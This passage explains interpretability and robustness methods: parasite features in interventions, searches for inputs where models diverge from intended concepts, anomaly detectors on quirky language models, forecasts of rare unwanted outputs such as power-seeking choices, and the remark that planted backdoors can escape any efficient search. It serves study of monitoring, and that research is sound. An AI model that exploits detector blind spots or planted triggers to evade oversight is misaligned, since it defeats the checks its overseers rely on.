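Another response is to test the map on new inputs. The flexible maps did well on held-back sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, but when the researchers tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that has captured how the model handles names should work on new ones, unlike a map that has only memorized answers. But this test detects overfitting only to the features that the experimenter thinks to vary.

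### Parasite features

Limiting researchers to linear maps rules out the answer sheet, but it doesn't rule out every false positive. In the later paper, Sutter and colleagues describe features that pass the usual tests because the map has joined two unrelated parts of the network. Swapping one variable under a linear map changes the activations by

new = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction the intervention reads, and w is the direction it writes to. The number in square brackets is how far apart the source and the base are along r. If the map is a rotation, r and w must be the same direction. For linear maps in general, they can differ as long as r · w = 1.

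Suppose a language model has learned to write "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. One of its activations records whether the subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1), but nothing later in the model uses it. Another records whether the subject is singular (−1) or plural (1) and determines the verb. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). The model correctly continues both with "is".

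Now suppose r = (1, 0), which reads gender, and w = (1, 1), which writes to both gender and number. With the man as base and the woman as source, the difference along r is 2, so the new activations are (−1, −1) + 2 · (1, 1) = (1, 1), and the model writes "are". The intervention itself created this link between gender and number, even though the experiment seems to show that the model uses a plural verb for women. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*.

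They prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions. In practice, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough. Training such a map on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model produced the link between gender and verb. In another experiment, on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they made the model's judgment of whether a review was positive or negative depend on the difference between sentences about food and those about entertainment.

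Those results are harmless because nobody would believe them. The carry is a more serious case because it is a reasonable hypothesis. Llama 3.1 gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but earlier researchers had used rotations to look for the carry in it and failed to find it. Using a slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a variable that passed the interchange test, which someone could easily have reported as a discovery. They give three reasons to think the variable is a parasite.

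First, the researchers also trained versions of the map in which the carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With the version for 7, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 84 instead of 91. Every version worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. The model is unlikely to have a variable for each of these numbers, so success with 10 isn't good evidence that it has a variable for 10.

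Second, they moved the model's state to many points in the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one direction, but the model's answers changed along a perpendicular direction. For a real feature, the grammatical number of a subject in the Pythia model, inputs with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding outputs.

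Third, they removed both coordinates from the model, a procedure called *ablation*. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random coordinates instead left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. Removing the supposed carry therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than removing random coordinates did, but the model could still add almost perfectly.

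Ablation can also mislead, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using that part. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and add that Llama may still store a carry variable non-linearly. Their definition is also open to dispute, because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent" without defining the term exactly. Gender and verb number are clearly independent in English, but the carry and the tens digit are related, so the case for a parasite there rests on the three kinds of evidence together. The experiment with other numbers is the most persuasive of the three, because it shows that the method would have confirmed false hypotheses just as readily.

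### Interpretability illusions and the reply

The idea of parasite features extends an earlier argument by Makelov and colleagues, who described an *interpretability illusion* involving two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that ordinary inputs don't vary along it, but activating it would change the output. Swapping values along a direction that lies between the two uses the first to activate the second, which changes the output.

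According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't misleading just because it uses a part of the activations that the output ignores. A small example supports this. Suppose a network sets two units to 1 for balls and −1 for blocks, but its output depends only on the second unit. The activations for balls and blocks then differ along a direction that combines both units. Swapping values along this direction also changes the ignored unit, but the direction is still the one the network uses to represent "round".

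The reply doesn't remove the problem, as a change to the example shows. Suppose instead that only the first unit tracks roundness. The second stays at 0 for every object, and the network computes its answers some other way, although pushing the second unit up or down would force a yes or a no. Swapping values along the same direction will still change the answer from no to yes when the source is a ball, and from yes to no when it is a block. The intervention therefore looks equally successful in both networks. To tell them apart, we have to check whether the second unit varies with roundness without an intervention.

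Checking for unnatural activations catches a dormant direction, but it would not catch every parasite feature. The model normally uses the activation for singular and plural, and an intervention on it can produce a state that some ordinary sentence would also have produced. The check would then find nothing, and the experimenter would have to notice that the sentence about the man would not have produced that state without the intervention.

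### Whether one explanation is needed

Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control a model, even if other explanations fit too. Méloux and colleagues call this argument pragmatic and take it seriously. They point out that physicists successfully use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any part of the network out of the explanation, or requiring the explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

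The pragmatic view is reasonable if the explanations agree about everything the developer needs to know. A developer who only wants to lower a model's answer by 10 can use a parasite feature. But a developer who asks whether a driving system has the intended concept of a pedestrian usually wants to know what it will do on roads where it hasn't been tested. Suppose one explanation attributes the braking to a variable for pedestrians, another attributes it to a variable for crosswalks with people on them, and both have perfect scores on the same photographs. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, these explanations make different predictions about someone crossing elsewhere, so the developer can't treat them as equally good. A photograph of that situation could show which is wrong, if someone has thought of both explanations.

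## Finding the inputs on which the model and the intended concept part

Before releasing a model, developers can search for inputs on which rival explanations of its behavior predict different answers, such as a photograph of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk, and ask people to label those inputs. Once the model is in use, developers usually have no labels to compare its answers with, so they have to rely on indirect warning signs.

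### The search procedure

Most searches follow the same steps:

1. List several rules that fit all the test results so far.
2. Find an input on which two of them give different answers.
3. Ask people for the right answer.
4. Discard the rules that got it wrong, and repeat.

The rules can be descriptions on paper or trained models. In the toy case, the earlier test of five objects (the large balls, the large blocks and the small red block) left eight possible concepts. Suppose the developers have thought of three of them: "round", "large ball" and "anything except the blocks in the test". Only "large ball" excludes the small red ball. People label that ball yes, which rules out "large ball". Of the other two, only "anything except the blocks in the test" includes the small blue block. People label that block no, so "round" is the only one of the three left.

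The developers then show the same two objects to their model. If it rejects the small red ball, and the label is right, they have conclusively found a diverging input, whatever else the model could have learned. If it gets both objects right, it could still have learned "every ball except the small blue one", which nobody listed. How much an unsuccessful search shows therefore depends on how good the list of rivals is and how well the developers searched for inputs that separate them.

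Choosing between rival concepts often takes few labels. If each label rules out half of the remaining rivals, ten labels are enough to narrow about 1,000 rivals down to one. Coming up with the rivals is harder, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Separating cues that coincided in training

When developers know that two features always occurred together in the training data, they can make or collect inputs that have only one of them, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A model can learn to detect the drain, and it will then do badly on untreated patients. The useful test images show collapsed lungs without a drain.

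Their experiments include a simpler case in which each input is a handwritten digit joined to a small photograph. In training, one class always combined a zero with a car, and the other always combined a one with a truck. The researchers wanted the model to use the photograph. They tested it on inputs that combined digits and photographs freely, so about half the combinations were new.

Models trained in the ordinary way scored no better than 50 per cent on this test, and neither did models trained with two methods designed to make them more robust. A model could score 50 per cent by guessing, or by reading every digit correctly and ignoring the photographs, which would make it right on all the familiar combinations and wrong on all the new ones. To tell these apart, a tester should score the two groups separately. A model that guessed would get about 50 per cent in each, while one that read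 only the digits would get 100 per cent on the familiar combinations and 0 on the new ones.

This kind of test is easy to run and interpret, but it finds only confusions that someone already suspects. A developer who had not noticed the drains would not think to look for X-rays without them.

### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, doesn't require anyone to name the cues. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head learns to give the right answers on the labelled training data. There is also a second collection of inputs, without labels, in which the cues don't always coincide. On these, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, which it measures by their mutual information:

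I = sum of P(a, b) · ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] over all pairs of answers a and b

This is zero when one head's answer is no help in predicting the other's.

In the balls and blocks example, suppose the labelled data contain only the red balls (yes) and the blue blocks (no), and the unlabelled data contain all eight objects. If one head has learned "round", the other is independent of it only if it accepts balls as often as blocks. The labelled data already require it to accept the two red balls and reject the two blue blocks. To accept as many blocks as balls, it must therefore reject both blue balls and accept both red blocks, so it learns "red".

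Rewarding the heads for disagreeing, though simpler, would let one head reverse the other's answers on the unlabelled inputs while relying on the same feature. If each answer is equally common, two heads that always disagree have mutual information of ln 2, the same as two heads that always agree.

After training, the method ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree. People label the top few, and the method selects the head with the most correct answers. In the toy case, labelling a single blue ball would be enough to choose between the heads.

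Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. The labelled set showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land, but the unlabelled set contained all four combinations. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of models trained separately in the ordinary way. Using labels to pick the better of these two models raised their figure only to 36.0 per cent, because neither had learned to rely on the bird.

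The method did less well on photographs of celebrities' faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent. A rival method reached 81.1 per cent when researchers could tune it using labels for the misleading attribute, but 40.6 per cent without them.

Instead of relying on a guess about particular cues, DivDis assumes that the unlabelled inputs include some on which the cues predict different labels, and that one of its heads learns the intended concept. If three cues coincide in the labelled data and there are only two heads, both heads may learn the wrong cues. DivDis also produces a new model instead of testing an existing one, though the inputs on which its heads disagree should make good tests for any model trained on the same data.

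### Making inputs that divide two models

If no collection of inputs separates two models, a computer can try to make one that does. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this with models that recognise handwritten digits. To make an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B as a 3, they used the score

score = min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

where P_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, while B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.80. The computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. The researchers treated an image as controversial if it reached 0.75.

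The search for controversial images needs no labels. The two models can't both be right about such an image, so people only need to look at the images the search produces to see which model is wrong, or whether both are.

In the main experiment, 30 people viewed 720 controversial images (20 for each pair of nine models) and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. Over the whole set, the model that best matched people's ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, not only how to assign labels. But no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. On the ordinary digits alone, models that had learned only to assign labels did better than the model that was best overall, so a tester who used only ordinary digits could have preferred a model that matched people less well on the controversial images.

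When both models in a pair had learned only to assign labels, the resulting images mostly looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a digit. One of these models made this mistake even though it had also trained on images that weren't digits.

How much such failures matter depends on what the developers claim. They are strong evidence against the claim that a model recognises digits the way people do, but a bank that uses the model to read cheques may never see such an image. Jones and colleagues, who forecast rare behaviour in language models, point out that optimising for failures can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck.

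Golan and colleagues also note that the search misses images that fool both models in the same way, because such images aren't controversial. Some controversial images are ambiguous to people too, which is one reason the researchers ran an experiment with many observers instead of relying on their own judgment.

### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

The methods so far need at least two rival rules. Another approach compares a single model directly with people, using *metamers*, which are physically different inputs that a system processes as if they were the same. If a network has learned to record only whether an object is red, a red block and a red ball are metamers for it, but anyone who looks at them can see that they differ.

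Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise objects and speech in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They took a natural image, recorded the network's activations in one layer, and adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations there. Because each layer in these networks depends only on the ones before it, all the later layers nearly matched too, and the network gave the same answer. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should put the new image in the same category as the original.

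In one experiment, 22 people sorted natural images and metamers from five well-known networks into 16 categories. For metamers made from the last layers, people did little better than chance (about 6 per cent), while the networks recognised the metamers as readily as the originals. Many of these images looked like noise. The results were similar for five more networks trained on larger collections of images, for networks trained without category labels, and for two speech networks whose metamers people had to match to one of 793 words.

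Earlier work had found that training networks on images with altered textures makes them rely more on shape, as people do. The researchers also tested networks trained this way, but people found their metamers no easier to recognise. Correcting one known difference between networks and people had evidently left many others. Training on images designed to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised those from late layers much less well than natural images.

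Other networks also tended to have trouble recognising the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network rather than required by the task. It also means a second network could screen metamers before people see them. Feather and colleagues consulted people only after making the images, whereas *MAME* uses people's feedback to guide the search.

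Metamers also limit other safeguards. From the matched layer onwards, a metamer's activations are almost the same as the natural image's, so the network will be just as confident about both, and a probe on one of those layers will give nearly the same output for both. Activations in earlier layers usually differ, so a detector that reads them has a better chance of telling the two images apart.

Like controversial images, metamers are strong evidence against agreement on all possible images but weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Feather and colleagues describe recognisable metamers as a necessary condition for a model to share human invariances. The condition is not sufficient, because a network could meet it and still be sensitive to changes that people ignore.

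### Using a model's internals to choose the inputs

A search that begins with noise can produce inputs unlike any the model will receive in use. Researchers can look for more realistic inputs by first identifying the cues a model uses. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this for an image classifier's "ox" category in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

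The researchers collected the pieces of images that activated each neuron most and passed them to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so that a picture of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree". This let them compare each neuron with a list of features the model should use, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and a list of unwanted ones. They also estimated how much each neuron contributed to the "ox" score.

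Some important neurons matched nothing on the researchers' initial list of concepts. The images that activated these neurons showed palm trees, watermarks and people from India, all of which often appeared in the ox photographs. Examining the model's internals has an advantage over separating known cues because it led the researchers to possible rival concepts that nobody had listed.

The researchers then used an image generator to make pictures with the unwanted cues but no ox. When the pictures had only one cue (a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person), the model still gave real ox photographs the higher "ox" score in more than 98 per cent of comparisons. When the pictures had all three cues, that share fell to 91 per cent, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for over half of them.

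These results show that the model uses the cues, but that any one of them is rarely enough to mislead it. A picture that puts a wrong class in the model's top five is not a diverging input if the top answer is still right. Inspecting the neurons could not have shown how much the cues mattered. Testing the model on pictures of oxen without carts or palm trees would show whether it also needs the cues.

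In the same paper, testing a model on new inputs showed that a repair hadn't worked. The model, which detected melanoma, a skin cancer, relied partly on red skin, plasters and the rulers that doctors place next to lesions. Dreyer and colleagues linked 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer to these cues and tried removing those neurons. They also tried retraining the model on images with the cues added at random. Both remedies slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But when the researchers gave images a reddish tint, the model without those neurons still lost more than 20 per cent of its accuracy on cases that weren't melanoma. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of the cues.

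The cue evidently still reached the output through parts of the network that the audit hadn't identified. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, and the accuracy of its label depends on how well CLIP matches pictures to words. Examining the model's internals is therefore useful for finding suspected mismatches, but the developers still have to check them with new inputs.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

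When a model is in use, people can't label every input to see whether it was right. One substitute is to train two models separately and count how often they disagree. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they differ. If d is the share of inputs on which they disagree and s is the share on which both are wrong, then

average error rate = d/2 + s

Without labels, we can observe the disagreement rate d but not the rate of shared mistakes s. If the models never make the same mistake, their average error rate is half the disagreement rate. If their mistakes are independent and each model has an error rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of inputs, so a disagreement rate of 18 per cent implies an error rate of 10 per cent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, whatever their error rate.

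With more than two possible answers, half the disagreement rate is still a lower bound on the average error rate, because at least one model is wrong whenever two differ. As two earlier examples show, this bound can be close to the true error rate or far below it. Mutlu's digit networks disagreed on 2.74 per cent of images, which gives a bound of 1.37 per cent, and their actual error rate was about 1.5 per cent. The BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained disagreed on about 7 per cent of ordinary examples, which gives a bound of about 3.5 per cent, but they were wrong about 16 per cent of the time.

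So the estimate works only if the models seldom share mistakes, which can't be established from the unlabelled data. Training the models to disagree doesn't solve the problem either. Two DivDis heads that have learned "round" and "red" disagree on four of the eight objects. Half that disagreement rate is 25 per cent, which is the correct average of their error rates, but one head is always right and the other is wrong half the time.

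### Abstaining when the rivals disagree

Disagreement can also be a reason not to answer. A cautious system might keep every rule that fits the labelled data, answer only when they all agree, and otherwise pass the input to a person. If the intended concept is one of those rules, every answer the system gives is right, because the intended concept gives the same answer.

How often such a system answers depends on the list of candidate rules. Suppose the labelled objects are the red balls and the blue blocks, and the candidates are the six rules about a single attribute. Only "round" and "red" fit the four labels, and they disagree about the other four objects, so the system abstains on half the objects. If all 256 concepts are candidates, 16 of them fit the labels. They split evenly on every unlabelled object, so the system answers only for objects that are already labelled. If the list is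 so short that it omits the intended concept, the system may answer confidently and be wrong.

The guarantee therefore depends on the same assumption as an identifying test set, that the intended concept is on a list narrow enough to be useful. Abstaining also has drawbacks. A spam filter can leave a doubtful message in the inbox, but a self-driving car on a busy road must still act when its model abstains, and there may be no time to consult a person.

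Many systems use a simpler rule and abstain when a single model's confidence is low. This helps with inputs that are difficult for the model, but not with a metamer or with a blue ball shown to a model that has confidently learned "red".

### Looking for unusual activations

Another warning sign is that a model's activations look different from those on trusted inputs, which suggests that the model is working in an unfamiliar way. In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, developers look for this sign, so they don't have to guess what will go wrong.

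A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. It records the average activations μ on trusted inputs and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary together, then scores new activations x by

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This measures how far x lies from the average, relative to the normal variation in each direction. If one activation usually varies by about 1 and another, independently, by about 10, a change of 5 contributes 5 to the distance in the first and 0.5 in the second.

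Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and other detectors on similar models. The earlier models answered correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, while these had 16 names of each kind. The trusted inputs were easy questions with names that get correct answers. The test used harder questions and new names, and the detector had to give higher scores to prompts with names that get wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for five of the tasks, averaged over many detectors. Guessing would score 0.5.

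| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic. On sentiment, they did about as well as guessing for both models. On questions about populations, the two models gave opposite results. No detector worked on every model and task. The results were worse overall for Llama, the more capable model, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. On some other tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect.

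It is also unclear what the successful detectors had found. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When the researchers added more names, detection became harder on nearly every task they compared, so the detectors had probably been relying partly on the names. With the additional names, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral still did slightly better on questions where the two kinds of prompt called for the same answer (0.828) than on those where they called for different ones (0.790). It seems to have detected that the model was in its Bob mode, whether or not this led to a mistake, which can be useful but is different from detecting a diverging input.

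Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when diverging inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is diverging, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 diverging inputs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Johnston and colleagues think current methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to test them.

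### Forecasting rare behaviour

If neither a search nor a detector has found a failure, developers may still want to know how often one is likely to happen. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which extend a line through the ten riskiest queries in a sample, address this for unwanted behaviour in language models. Besides the risk of the single worst query, they forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

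total risk = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

where qᵢ is the probability that query i produces it. This can be high even if every query is nearly safe. With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, the total risk is about 63 per cent.

The forecasts are rough, but much more accurate than those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the sample. For the worst query, the average error over all the settings was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They took small samples in which no instruction had made the model choose the bad option, and forecast how often an instruction would do so in a larger set. The average error was a factor of about 11, compared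 with more than 12,000 for the bell curve.

Both experiments assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, for instance by adapting their attacks to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast with real queries after release, which would help if usage changes gradually.

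A forecast gives a rate, but developers also need examples if they want to find out what causes a failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing them. Given a model and an unwanted behaviour S, the aim is to sample transcripts y with the probabilities they would have if the behaviour occurred:

P(y | S) = P(y) / P(S), for transcripts that show the behaviour

The benchmark measures how many runs of the model it takes to build such a sampler, how realistic and varied the samples are, and how often they show the behaviour.

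Its main result is that no earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which runs the original model until it has produced enough examples and then trains a copy on them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts, collecting 1,000 examples this way would take about a billion runs, so the baseline is least practical for the rarest failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists other recent methods, some of which use activations to guide the estimate. All such methods need a way to recognise the behaviour. This is easy for swearing or a sudden change of language, which a program can detect, but much harder for a subtle error of reasoning.

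### What a search can miss

The search procedure relies on people to label what it finds correctly. If a search turned up a fraud too clever for the auditors in the earlier example, they would label the accounts honest, discard the rule that detects fraud and keep the one that predicts their own verdicts. More searching of this kind would only make the mistake more certain. But the auditors can treat a disagreement between two good models as a reason to investigate for longer before they decide.

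Shared errors are harder to notice because they produce no disagreement. If every rival has learned that pedestrians appear only at crosswalks, no comparison between them will single out a person crossing elsewhere. Rivals trained on different data and rules written by people are less likely to share such a mistake. But the developers can't measure how much the rivals have in common by counting their disagreements, just as they couldn't measure the error rate that way.

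Someone may also have planted a diverging input deliberately, and under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted divergences provably escape every efficient search.
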